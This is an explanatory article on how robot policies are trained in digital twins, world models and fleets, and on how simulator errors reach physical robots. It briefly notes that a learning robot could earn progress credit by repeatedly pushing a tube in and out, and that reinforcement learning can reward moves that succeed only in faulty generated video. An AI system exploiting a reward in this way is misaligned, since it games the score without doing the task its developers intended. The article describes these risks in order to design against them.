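# Digital Twins and Fleet Learning for Robots: How They Work, How Errors Spread, and Who Oversees Them

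## Robots that learn from simulation and from one another

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular machine and its surroundings. Fleet learning means improving one control program with the experience of many robots, then sending the improved program to all of them. Robot developers increasingly combine the two. A robot practises in simulation before it handles real objects, and once dozens or thousands of copies are at work, developers use their recordings in the next round of training. This process can spread a new skill or a mistake to every robot within days.

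### How a robot gets its policy

A robot with two arms might pack phones into boxes at a factory bench. It has to lift a phone off a tray, lay it in a cardboard insert, add a cable and close the lid. Cameras show it the bench, and sensors report the angle of each joint. Many times a second, a learned program called the policy turns those readings into the robot's next movement.

Older industrial robots have no policy in this sense. An engineer writes out the path, and if the tray sits two centimetres to the left, the gripper misses. Sri Elaprolu, who directs a science and engineering team at Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, told reporters in December 2026 that such a robot could handle only the situations its programmers had thought of. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported his remarks in *云计算大厂物理AI布局公开* (2026).

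The most common way to produce a policy is imitation learning. A person steers the two arms through the job by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images, the joint angles and the person's movements. One recorded attempt, from start to success or failure, is an episode. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains how the model learns from these recordings. The model receives the images and the robot's state at one moment and predicts the next movement. The training software compares that prediction with what the person did and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. A 40-second episode sampled 50 times a second yields 2,000 comparisons. Engineers call this basic form of imitation learning behavioural cloning.

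Behavior cloning has a well-known weakness. Recordings of a competent person packing phones contain few moments in which a phone has slipped halfway out of the gripper. A small error therefore takes the robot into a situation that the training data hardly covers, where it is likely to make a larger one. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a cloned policy errs with some small probability at each step, the expected total error can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple it. One remedy is to let the robot work and have a person take over when it gets into trouble. Developers call the takeover an intervention, and the recording of it shows how to get out of a bad position, which the original demonstrations rarely show.

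In reinforcement learning, the robot learns from a score instead of a demonstration. The developer might award a point when the lid closes over a phone lying flat, and deduct one when a phone hits the floor. Training shifts the policy toward the actions that earned more, to maximise the expected total score over an episode. This can produce better movements than the demonstrator's, but it takes many attempts, and most of the early ones are bad and could damage real phones. Developers often start with imitation, then refine the policy with reinforcement learning.

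Many newer policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the black phone in the left-hand box", and output movements. Telexistence, a Japanese company, runs VLAs on robots that work at convenience-store checkouts; human operators first drive the robots through real tasks to make the demonstrations, according to AWS. Such large models are also called robot foundation models. *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes them as learning from such a broad range of robot data that a single model can serve different tasks and different machines. Two robots that look nothing alike may therefore share the same policy and the same faults.

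Researchers have also tried controlling robots with general frontier models, the kind behind chatbots, instead of a specialised policy. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), these models performed best when they only specified the position the gripper should reach and conventional software worked out the joint movements. They scored 18.3 percentage points lower when they had to specify the motion frame by frame.

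### Simulators, models, shadows and twins

A simulator calculates how objects move and collide, and what a camera would see. A generic simulator might include a two-armed robot at a bench that isn't modeled on any particular real bench, with weights and friction set to values that someone judged plausible.

For closer copies, manufacturing engineers often use a classification that Werner Kritzinger and colleagues published in 2018, based on how data travels between the copy and the machine. In a digital model, people update the copy by hand. An engineer might measure the packing robot and its bench once and reproduce them in software. If a gripper pad wears smooth the following month, the copy still has an unworn pad until someone edits it. In a digital shadow, the real robot sends its readings to the copy automatically, so the worn pad shows up as slipping phones and the copy's friction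 value changes to match. In a digital twin in the strict sense, data also travels automatically from the copy to the robot. The software works out a firmer grip in the copy and sends the new setting to the real arms.

The distinction matters for safety because an error in a strict twin can change how the physical robot behaves before anyone has seen the error. A digital model becomes outdated. A digital shadow stays current, but a person still decides how to act on the information it provides.

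The digital twin comes from product engineering. In 2002 Michael Grieves, then at the University of Michigan, presented a scheme in which a physical product and its virtual counterpart exchange data throughout the product's life. He credits the name to John Vickers of NASA. NASA's 2010 draft technology roadmap described a digital twin as a simulation that mirrors the life of a particular flying vehicle, and said it should use inputs including physical models, sensor updates and "fleet history". NASA therefore wanted twins to use the records of sister craft well before anyone trained robot policies this way.

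Robotics papers often use "digital twin" more loosely, for any real scene rebuilt in a simulator, such as a kitchen reconstructed from photographs, even if the simulation has no live connection to the real kitchen. Companies use the term similarly. Amazon used what it called digital twins to work through dozens of prototypes of Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms for handling packages, and Inside Retail describes digital twins as an advanced form of simulation using real physics. Amazon's engineers could also train the robot's foundation model in the simulator. Amazon unveiled Blue Jay in October 2025 (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*) and had stopped using it in operations by late February 2026, though it kept the underlying technology. In most robotics usage, a digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular robot and its surroundings, fitted to measurements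 of the real ones. The strict definition also requires the copy to stay up to date.

A world model is a newer kind of simulator that learns from recordings instead of using hand-written physics. It is a neural network that predicts what a robot's cameras would show next if the robot made a given movement. *DreamFAR* (2026), from Amazon's FAR robotics group and three American universities, presents a world model trained from scratch on teleoperated robot data, with no internet video. A person can steer a robot inside it at ten steps a second, and it keeps generating a scene for minutes across more than 1,000 tasks. Its developers used it to evaluate policies and to supply some of the policies' training data. Because the simulator learns from robot recordings, gaps in the recordings can turn into gaps in the simulated world.

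### Why robot data is scarce

Language models learned from text on the internet. GPT-3, released in 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments), and the research group Epoch AI has estimated that around 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist. Potter points out that there is no comparable public data for robots. A web page about packing phones doesn't include the joint angles a robot would need to do the task.

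Somebody therefore has to produce the data, and teleoperation occupies a robot and a person for every hour of it. If the packing robot needs a minute per episode, including the time to reset the bench, 10,000 episodes take about 167 hours, or roughly four working weeks. The operator usually cannot feel what the gripper touches, so demonstrations of delicate work are clumsy. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the data companies collect turns out to be useful. Teleoperation remains in use because its recordings match what the real robot can physically do.

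Some of the demand for robots comes from the need for data. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, lists data production and research among the main uses of humanoid robots, and notes that the Chinese maker Leju has put its robots in several data production and training centres. It also describes unstaffed pharmacies and other shops as important places to train robots.

Large-scale pretraining may reduce the amount of robot data needed for each task. Generalist AI, a robotics company, claims that its GEN-1 model reaches its results with about one hour of robot data per task. But the model is first pretrained on a very large general dataset, so the problem of getting enough data has moved to pretraining.

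Simulation and working fleets can both ease the shortage of training data. A simulator can run thousands of packing robots in parallel without breaking any real phones, but it only approximates the behaviour of friction, soft cardboard and tangled cables. A working fleet records real data as it does its job. Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines, trained its PRIME-1 model on 20 million images from more than 150,000 hours of operation in American warehouses. One robot running around the clock would need about 17 years to log that many hours, while a hundred would need about nine weeks. However, a fleet must already be at work before it can supply data, and it mostly records the situations its current policy leads it into. Developers therefore usually train the first policy in simulation until it is usable, then improve it with data from the fleet.

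### The loop from twin to fleet and back

Suppose the maker of the packing robot has 200 of these robots in four factories, all running the same policy. They form a fleet, which is a set of robots that run one policy, or versions of it, in separate places.

Engineers first measure one bench and build its digital twin. They train a policy in the twin, perhaps starting from a VLA and a few hundred teleoperated episodes, and test it in simulation and then on a few physical robots. A large network runs too slowly and uses too much power on a robot's onboard computer, so they shrink it by storing its parameters at lower numerical precision, a step called quantisation. Each robot then downloads the new policy through a network in an over-the-air update.

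Each robot has to download the policy because motion control and safety responses need computing power on the machine itself, as 智东西 notes. Every improvement therefore means replacing the copy on every robot.

The 200 robots now pack phones and record what happens. They send back some of their episodes, typically the failures and interventions. Engineers discard the useless ones, add the rest to the training data, correct the twin where it has proved wrong, retrain the policy and send it back to the robots. Cloud companies sell this whole loop as a package. In AWS's version, as Elaprolu described it, operating and simulation data collect in cloud storage, a training service builds the model, simulation refines the policy, another service delivers it to the robots, and their operating data returns to storage.

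Elaprolu placed quantisation after testing. Quantisation compresses the network and slightly changes its behaviour, so a developer who follows this order and does not test again deploys an untested version of the policy to the robots.

### The present scale

The total number of robots in use is a poor guide to how many learn together. The International Federation of Robotics counts more than five million industrial robots at work, according to AWS, but a great many of them repeat fixed programs. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, across more than 300 facilities. It has built a model called DeepFleet that predicts how mobile robots on a warehouse floor will get in one another's way. Amazon says DeepFleet helps assign tasks and steer robots around congestion, and raises the efficiency of its robot deployments by 10%. DeepFleet manages traffic, which is a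 different job from deciding how a gripper closes on a parcel. Amazon's FAR-1 model reportedly runs on about 500 robots in production, which would be one for every 2,000 the company has deployed.

Robotaxis fit the definition of a fleet more closely, because one company operates the cars and each car runs a version of the same driving software. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, had the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States at the end of 2025. It listed 3,067 vehicles in a software recall that December.

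Shipments of humanoid robots are growing fastest. Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 in 2025, according to a count by the research firm Omdia reported in Fortune (2026). DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台* (2026) cites Counterpoint figures of over 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and over 38,000 in the first nine months. Shops, theme parks and public venues accounted for most of the growth. In August, Counterpoint projected more than 50,000 for the full year.

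These numbers are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that for the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted over 22,000 humanoids worldwide and Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese vendors alone. The three groups agree that the numbers are rising, and they agree on who leads. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

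The robots' uses matter more here than their number. Counterpoint Research attributes more than 60% of shipments in the first half of the year to entertainment, performance, data production and research combined, about 19% to service and guidance, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehousing and logistics. A humanoid rented out to dance at a shopping centre may never send an episode back to anyone, and a university that buys one will probably write its own policy for it. None of the shipment counts separates such machines from those that share a policy and learn from one another.

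## Building a digital twin and training a robot in it

A robot often learns its first policy in a digital copy of one place, whether or not it later joins a fleet. For the phone-packing robot, that place is its factory bench. Engineers scan the bench and rebuild its shapes and surfaces in software. They give every object a weight and a friction value, adjust those values to match recordings of real motion, and train a policy in the copy. Then they load the policy onto the real arms.

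### From a video to objects with weight

The scan is usually a video or a set of photographs from many angles. Software works out where the camera was for each image and rebuilds the scene in three dimensions. The result can be a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. The simulator's physics engine, which calculates motion and collisions, uses the mesh to work out when the gripper touches the box.

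Gaussian splatting instead produces a cloud of soft, coloured, partly transparent blobs. The software adjusts their positions, sizes and colours until pictures rendered from the cloud match the photographs. These pictures can look very lifelike, which matters for a policy that works from camera images. But the blobs have no solid surface, so a simulated gripper would pass through them.

Developers therefore tend to combine splats and meshes. *D-REX* (2026) uses splatting to turn a scanned video into simulation-ready objects, then aligns a mesh of each object with the simulated scene to get the object's shape and its position relative to the robot arm. In *Real2Worlds2Real*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use splats for cluttered backgrounds and meshes for whatever the robot might touch. They also have to delete the splats that show a movable object in its original position. Otherwise, an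 image of the phone would stay on the tray after the simulated phone had moved.

Size has to be determined separately, because a small box close to the camera looks the same as a large one further away. A marker or other object of known size in the scene provides the scale.

Policies trained on splat-rendered images transfer fairly well to real robots. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, reports that such policies succeeded on 86.25% of real attempts in SplatSim, a 2025 system, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. The survey adds that more realistic images do not correct errors in how the simulator handles contact.

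Contact depends on properties that a camera doesn't record. Software can estimate an object's mass by multiplying its volume by an assumed density. For a phone measuring 15 by 7 by 0.8 centimetres, at 2.2 grams per cubic centimetre, that gives about 185 grams, which is plausible. The same method would make a closed, empty box far too heavy, because it treats the box as solid. Friction and stiffness start as guesses based on the material. The box lid also needs a hinge with an axis, a range of movement and some resistance.

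The robot's own motors need a model too. Many simulators assume that a motor delivers exactly the torque (turning force) that the policy commands, up to a limit. Real motors fall short under heavy load. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, used this correction:

delivered torque = κ · tanh(commanded torque / κ)

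For small commands, the delivered torque nearly equals the commanded torque. For large ones, it levels off at κ, which the developers estimated separately for the hip, thigh and calf motors of a four-legged robot. With this correction, the robot's error in a forward jump fell by 45%.

A physics engine's default values can be badly wrong. Gu and colleagues compared estimates of friction, bounciness and pendulum length with reference values on seven tasks. The defaults of PhysX, a widely used engine, were off by 119.4% on average. Textbook values supplied by a language model were off by 25.0%, and values fitted to video of the moving objects were off by 4.2%.

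### Fitting the copy to real motion

That fitting is called system identification. Engineers record the real robot, replay the same commands in the simulator, and change the simulator's parameters until the two motions agree as closely as possible:

θ̂ = arg min over θ of Σₜ ‖xₜ(real) − xₜ(sim, θ)‖²

Here θ is the list of unknown parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients. The recorded state of the robot and objects at time t is xₜ(real), and the simulated state at the same time with parameters θ is xₜ(sim, θ). The formula adds up the squared differences between the two states over the recording, and θ̂ is the set of parameter values that gives the smallest total.

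Sobanbabu and colleagues did this for a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot carrying an extra 4.7 kilograms, about a third of its weight. They cut the recordings into short clips and started each simulated clip from the recorded state. The software then tried a batch of parameter sets in parallel and drew the next batch from around those that best matched the recordings. Mixing clip lengths worked best, because very short clips miss effects that take time to build up, while in long ones small errors grow until the comparison becomes unstable.

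The recordings also have to contain motion that depends on the parameter being estimated. A phone that never slides provides no information about sliding friction. So after a first round of fitting, the developers had software choose the commands for a second round to narrow down the parameters as much as possible. These commands made the robot move faster and use more gaits that strained the motors.

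A twin in the strict sense has to keep correcting itself after this initial fit. *GaussTwin* (Cai, Jansonnie and colleagues, 2026) does this in real time alongside a robot arm. Its physics simulation predicts where the objects will go. The software then compares a rendered view of that prediction with the camera image and moves the simulated objects to reduce the difference.

### One unknown friction coefficient

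Suppose the packing robot has to push a phone so that it slides 10 centimetres and stops in the cardboard insert. If the phone leaves the gripper at speed v, it slides a distance

d = v² / (2μg)

where μ is the friction coefficient between phone and bench and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s². The true μ is 0.30, but nobody has measured it and an engineer enters 0.20. In the simulator the robot learns to push at 0.63 metres a second and hits the target every time. On the real bench the phone stops after 6.7 centimetres.

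With system identification, the engineer first makes three test pushes at 0.6 metres a second, and the phone slides 6.0, 6.3 and 6.1 centimetres. The simulator predicts 9.2 centimetres for μ = 0.20, 6.1 for μ = 0.30 and 4.6 for μ = 0.40. The squared differences between the predicted and measured distances add up to about 28, 0.05 and 7, so 0.30 clearly fits best of the three. A policy trained with this value pushes the phone at 0.77 metres a second, and the phone reaches the insert.

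Domain randomization does without the measurement. The simulator draws a new μ for each practice attempt, and training looks for the policy with the best average result:

π* = arg max over π of E[J(π, θ)], with θ drawn from p(θ)

J(π, θ) is the expected total score, or return, of policy π in a simulator with parameters θ. E is the average over p(θ), the range of parameters that the developer considers possible. He and Xu trace the visual form of the method to 2017 work by Tobin and colleagues. Tobin's team trained an object detector entirely on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres.

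If μ can be anything from 0.10 to 0.50 and the score falls with the square of the miss, the best single push is 0.63 metres a second, almost the same as with the bad guess. Hard pushes overshoot so far on a slippery bench that their average score drops, so training produces a gentler compromise that falls short on the real bench. *Phys2Real* (2025) describes this tendency as defaulting to "averaged behaviors".

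| Training method | Friction in the simulator | Learned push | Slide on the real bench (μ = 0.30) | Slide if the bench becomes slippery (μ = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.20 | 0.63 m/s | 6.7 cm | 20 cm |
| System identification | 0.30 | 0.77 m/s | 10.0 cm | 30 cm |
| Wide randomization | 0.10–0.50 | 0.63 m/s | 6.7 cm | 20 cm |
| Identification, then narrow randomization | 0.25–0.35 | 0.76 m/s | 9.8 cm | 29 cm |

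The last column shows how wide randomization helps when the surface changes. If someone polishes the bench, the policy fitted to the old surface overshoots by 20 centimetres, and the widely randomized policy overshoots by 10 centimetres.

A policy with a short memory can do better than either. It makes the gentle push, sees the phone travel 6.7 centimetres, and can infer that μ is about 0.30. A second push covers the remaining 3.3 centimetres. Rapid motor adaptation, a method from 2021, gave a walking robot this ability. He and Xu report that part of the robot's network estimated the physical conditions from recent motion and adapted within a fraction of a second. *Phys2Real* combines such adaptation with an initial estimate that a model makes from images of the object.

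### Measure first, randomize the rest

Time on the real robot is scarce, so developers need to know how much of it to spend on measurement. Rizvi and Tomar (2026) tested this with a simulated pendulum in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* One simulator stood in for the real machine, with its parameters hidden and the pendulum's weight and length set to 2.0 and 1.5. The training simulator started with both at 1.0. Scores were negative, and closer to zero was better.

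Without any measurements, policies scored about −771. Ten measured runs raised that to −344, and another forty barely helped. Randomizing over the whole plausible range, which included the true values, gave −749, hardly better than the original −771. With any measured data, widening the range around the estimate never improved the score. After fifty runs, the estimates still had a little over half of their original error, so a twin can apparently be good enough to train in even when some of its numbers are wrong.

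Rizvi and Tomar point out that the test favored measurement. Both simulators used the same equations, so some choice of weight and length had to be correct. In a real machine, cables snag and gears have play, and if the simulator leaves those effects out, no setting of its parameters reproduces them. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful in such cases.

Results from a physical robot also favor fitting the model over heavy randomization, though less consistently. Sobanbabu and colleagues compared their fitted Go2 model with the manufacturer's model plus the added load, under both ordinary and heavy randomization. Compared with ordinary randomization, heavy randomization increased the error by 75% in a forward jump and by 40% in a turning jump. The fitted model cut those errors by 52% and 63%. But when the robot had to hold a commanded tilt, heavy randomization reduced the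 error by 15%, more than the first round of fitting did. The developers suspect that their first recordings contained too little tilting. The second round of fitting reduced the error more than heavy randomization did. All the fitted policies also trained with ordinary randomization, so the study supports fitting the model first and then training with an ordinary amount of randomization.

### Training in the copy and moving to the robot

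Once the copy is ready, training can be very fast. He and Xu cite a 2022 project in which thousands of simulated four-legged robots practised in parallel and learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty. The resulting policy worked on the physical robot.

A simulator also contains exact information that no real sensor provides, such as the position of a phone hidden behind the gripper. Developers can first train a "teacher" policy with this information. They then train a "student" policy to produce the same movements from camera images and joint readings alone, and only the student runs on the robot.

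The scoring rule still has to be written, but a language model can do this. In a system called Eureka, the model writes and revises the rule's code, and the resulting rules beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. According to He and Xu, it is an open question whether such automation extends to choices that affect safety.

RialTo (2024) combined these steps. It scanned real scenes to build digital twins, used reinforcement learning in the twins to improve policies first trained by imitation, and transferred the improved policies back to the robot. These policies were over 67 percentage points more robust than those trained by imitation alone. In industry, NVIDIA offers software that connects a robot's policy to simulated sensors and motors in a digital twin of a whole factory, so companies can test mixed fleets before deployment.

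The simplest way to transfer a policy is to load it onto the robot and leave it unchanged. The robot usually performs somewhat worse than it did in simulation, so developers often let it continue learning on the real task. They then get less feedback than in the simulator, where software can check at every step whether the phone is lying flat. On the real bench, they have to rely on a camera image, and often the only feedback is whether the whole attempt succeeded.

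### Taking the score to the real robot as well

Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) at the University of Science and Technology of China address that loss in *TwinBridge*, published in November. They transfer from the twin both a policy and a second network that estimates from camera images how far the task has progressed. They tested the method on five laboratory tasks: lifting a centrifuge tube from a rack, removing the lid of a Petri dish, loading a tube into a centrifuge, attaching a pipette tip, and pipetting.

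The twin combines Gaussian splats for appearance with a physics engine for motion. While a simulated robot loads a tube, the engine tracks which objects touch, how well the tube lines up with its hole, and how deep it has gone in. The software turns these values into labels for each simulated image, so nobody has to label the images by hand. Some labels mark events, such as "the grasp is secure" or "the tube has cleared the rack", and another gives progress as a number from 0 to 1.

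Moving towards the centrifuge counts as progress only if the robot is holding the tube. The software therefore keeps a record of each attempt and credits each event only once, after the events that must come before it. Between events, the robot gets credit only for progress beyond its previous best, so it gets none for pulling a tube out and pushing it back to the same depth. Without that rule, a learning robot might well find that it gets more credit for repeatedly moving the tube in and out than for finishing the task.

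The ledger becomes a reward through this formula:

rₜ = base reward + β(γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ) + penalties for invalid actions

The base reward covers the final outcome and a small penalty for each step. β sets the weight of the progress reward, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Φₜ is the credit collected so far, Cₜ, divided by γᵗ. During an attempt, the middle term simplifies to β(Cₜ₊₁ − Cₜ)/γᵗ, so the robot receives a progress reward only at the steps where its credit grows. When the attempt ends, Φ drops to zero, which cancels all of that credit. A robot that reaches milestones and then drops the tube gains nothing overall from progress rewards, but it gets much more frequent feedback along the way. The formula is based on a 1999 result by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell on rewards that can speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

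The real robot has no exact contact values, so it uses the second network instead. This network is trained on automatically labelled simulated images and a small set of real images labelled by people, and is then kept fixed while the policy learns. An event is added to the ledger once the network has given it a probability above 0.7 for two observations in a row. A person can take control at any time, and those corrections are also used as training data.

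After at most 25 minutes of real practice per task, the robot succeeded without human help in 98% of attempts, counting the final ten at each task.

| Method | Mean success over the last ten attempts per task |
|---|---|
| TwinBridge | 98% |
| TwinBridge without the simulated starting policy | 92% |
| HG-DAgger (learns from human corrections) | 76% |
| HIL-ConRFT (reward for the final outcome only) | 44% |
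| HIL-SERL (reward for the final outcome only) | 4% |

The comparison between 92% and 44% is the most informative because the two versions differ mainly in the reward. TwinBridge uses HIL-ConRFT's learning method, and neither version starts with a policy trained in simulation. Starting with one added only six percentage points to the final result, but in tube pickup it cut the time to reach 80% success from 9.2 minutes to 3.9.

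The tests were small. The 98% success rate comes from the last 50 attempts of training, 49 of which succeeded, and not from a separate test. Sun and colleagues also checked the progress network on 50 real recordings, where it scored 99.3% on a standard measure of how accurately it recognised events. All of those recordings showed successful attempts, so the check did not measure how often the network would wrongly credit an event in a failed one. Such an error would reward the real robot for a mistake.

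### An AI agent that builds the worlds

Building a twin by hand takes skilled work for every new scene. In *Real2Worlds2Real*, also from November 2026, an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra builds the twin from images or video of the scene and a description of the task. The agent writes scripts for Blender, a 3D modelling program, to build the objects. It chooses which tools to use and can return to an earlier step when something turns out wrong.

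The agent then makes "digital cousins", which are variations of the finished twin that still allow the same task. A cousin of the packing bench might have a wider box, a different phone, dimmer light, and the tray on the other side, but the lid's hinge would still work and the arms would still have room to move. Basic domain randomization changes numbers such as friction or brightness within one scene, whereas cousins also change the objects and the layout.

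The agent checks the world it builds by comparing rendered views with the original images. It also runs simulated interactions to test whether joints move properly and objects rest stably. If one of these tests fails, it revises the object or its parameters. If there are recordings of real motion, the agent replays the same interaction in simulation and adjusts friction and other values to match the recording. Cousins must also pass tests of appearance, stability and feasibility.

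The checks make a large difference, but they don't catch everything. Gu and colleagues rebuilt real scenes and simulated gravity for 1.25 seconds. They counted an object as stable if it moved less than a centimetre and turned less than five degrees, and they lowered the score for missing or invented objects. The full system scored 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.24 without the cycle of checks and corrections and 0.10 for a fixed sequence of steps without an agent.

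For the robot tests, the developers first trained a policy on 60 real demonstrations per task. They then refined it by reinforcement learning, either on the real robot or in a twin, using the same amount of data for each. Each result comes from 30 attempts on the real robot.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Refined on the real robot | Refined in the agent's twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 66.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
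| Stack cups | 53.3% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Fit a gear | 43.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Take out a tissue and wipe | 46.7% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Tighten a bottle cap | 53.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

Practice in the twin worked at least as well as practice on the real robot in all five tasks, although in cup stacking the difference was a single attempt. Gu and colleagues credit part of this to the simulator's wider range of object positions for the same amount of data. The twin also had to reproduce object shapes accurately. A competing system, SimFoundry, rebuilt the gears without teeth, and after practice in its twin the robot fitted gears successfully 40% of the time, slightly less often than before.

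This comparison used only twins, and the evidence for cousins comes from simulation. The developers kept the number of demonstrations at 1,000 while increasing the number of training worlds from 10 to 1,000, and success in 100 unfamiliar scenes rose steadily. In a related test, a cup-stacking policy trained across nine scenes succeeded in 93% of attempts in the original twin and 73% in unfamiliar scenes. It is reasonable to expect a similar benefit on physical robots, but the developers didn't measure it separately.

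The agent also saves procedures that worked and reuses them. When it built a world for cutting a lemon, procedures from related tasks halved the text it processed and generated, from 28.1 to 13.9 million tokens. A flawed procedure that passed the checks could spread to later worlds in the same way.

### Training inside generated video

The methods described so far rely on a physics engine, which needs shapes and friction values as inputs. A learned world model such as DreamFAR doesn't need these inputs, so it could in principle simulate a tangled cable that nobody knows how to describe in equations.

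However, general video generators are a poor substitute for measured physics. In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) filmed and tracked real objects, then gave six video models the first image and a description of what should happen. A real wooden block accelerated down a slope at 2.58 m/s², and the closest model produced 2.06. For a metal block, the true value was 2.67 and the closest model produced 0.43. A falling ball in the videos accelerated at no more than 1.84 m/s² instead of 9.81. Many of the videos still looked plausible. Physics engines did well on sliding blocks, where in the best cases their errors were smaller than the variation between repeated real trials, but they did poorly on bouncing balls, fast-moving cloth and foam.

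Those video models were not trained on the particular robot and task, so developers who want to use one as a practice environment add that training. In *WoVR+*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) began with a VLA trained on 100 demonstrations for each of six tasks. They ran it 120 times per task on real robots and used the recordings to adapt an existing video generator, so that it predicted several camera views from the robot's joint commands. The VLA then practised entirely in generated video, while another network judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Average success on the real robots rose from 39.2% to 55.8%, with 20 attempts per task before and after.

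The main danger is that the generated video shows an outcome that would not happen in reality, which the developers call hallucination. For example, a box lid might appear to close even though the gripper missed it. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it reinforces any movement that earns a reward, including movements that only work in the faulty video.

The errors also build up, since each generated image becomes the starting point for the next. One test task, packing a phone, took about 70 seconds and had four stages: positioning the base of the box, placing the phone, turning and handing over the lid, and closing it with both arms. When the model generated the whole sequence from the beginning, objects drifted or vanished, and the model increasingly overestimated how often the robot would complete the later stages.

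Zhou and colleagues therefore started each practice attempt from a real recording of the beginning of one stage, so the model had to generate only a short stretch. With equal practice on all four stages, success at the complete task, measured over 20 real attempts, rose from 30% to 75%. Practising the whole sequence from the start had raised success to 50–55%.

How practice was divided among the stages mattered as much as the short stretches. In another version, the robot practiced each stage only as often as it would normally have reached it, so it got little practice at the last one, closing the lid. It then closed the lid in only 4 of the 18 attempts that reached that stage, and overall success fell to 20%, lower than before any practice in the world model.

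## How errors in a digital twin reach the physical robot

A policy that packs every phone in simulation may drop some of them at the real bench. Engineers call this difference in performance the sim-to-real gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, distinguish it from differences between the two environments, such as a wrong friction value. For a policy π, the gap in performance is

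G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J, as before, is the expected total score. A twin can be wrong in many ways and still leave a small gap if the policy tolerates the errors. A twin that is right almost everywhere can leave a large one if the policy depends on the one thing that is wrong.

Errors reach the robot in four ways. The twin may have the wrong physics or produce the wrong images. It may leave out a situation that the robot later meets. Training may reward behavior that works only because of a fault in the simulator. The real site may also change after engineers measure it.

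### Wrong physics and wrong images

*PGDG* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that learned in simulation to handle objects, including one made of cardboard. In 40 real trials on each of four tasks, the most common failure was unexpected slipping. The simulator treated the cardboard as rigid, but real cardboard compresses and its edges become rounded, which lowered the friction and changed the direction of the contact forces. System identification would struggle to correct this error, because changing the friction value cannot make a rigid model deform.

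Sometimes the simulator leaves out an interaction. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), a robot had to use a cup to catch a ball on a string. The simulated string could pass through the robot, so the policy never practised handling tangles. On the real robot, the string sometimes wrapped around the arm.

Simulated camera images can also cause errors. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned video scans of real rooms into simulated test scenes. To find out why policies behaved differently in simulation, they combined real robot motion with simulated camera images and concluded that the images were the main source of error. They suspect the cause is slight differences in lighting and missing shadows between objects, which a person would hardly notice.

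### How small errors compound

Errors carry over from one moment to the next in a physics engine, as they do in generated video. Suppose that, from the same state and after the same movement, the twin's next state differs from the real one with probability at most e. Now picture the simulated and real robots running side by side from the same start. The chance that they still match after H steps is at least (1 − e)^H. Runs that match to the end have the same outcome, so only the remaining runs can change the success rate:

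|success rate in the twin − success rate on the robot| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H

With e = 0.001, the two success rates can differ by up to about 26 percentage points over 300 steps, which is six seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second. Over 3,000 steps, or one minute, they can differ by 95 points, so a perfect score in the twin would guarantee a real success rate of only 5%.

This worst case assumes that every mismatch turns a success into a failure. In a typical mismatch, a phone lands two millimetres to the left, the camera shows where it is, and the policy adjusts the next movement. If the policy recovers from 95% of mismatches, only about 0.00005 mismatches per step do lasting harm, and the largest difference over 3,000 steps falls to about 14 points. *PGDG* credits this kind of recovery for its real-world results. On all four tasks, policies trained on its physically simulated data did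 better than policies whose training data varied only the objects' positions.

In practice, the formula also misses small errors. No simulator predicts a position exactly, so engineers have to set a tolerance and count only larger differences as mismatches. The differences they leave out can add up too.

A learned simulator's accuracy one step ahead can be a misleading guide to its accuracy over longer periods. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published neural network that predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Networks trained to predict only the next step were more accurate one step ahead than networks trained on their own eight-step predictions, but their errors two seconds ahead were 2.6 times as large. Compression also harmed longer predictions more. After Singh removed 30% of a network's weights, it kept 90% of its advantage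 over a forecast of "no change" one step ahead, but only 39% two seconds ahead.

### Situations missing from the twin

Simulating soft ground takes a lot of computing, so developers often train walking robots on flat, rigid surfaces. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), the resulting policies fail on real carpet or grass.

Recordings from a real robot can fill a gap in a simulator only if they cover the missing situation. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a two-legged robot that fell when it tried to walk backwards. Its developers wanted to correct their simulator with data from the robot, but the robot fell too soon to supply any valid examples of backward walking. The corrected simulator therefore didn't reproduce the fall, and policies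 retrained in it failed in the same way.

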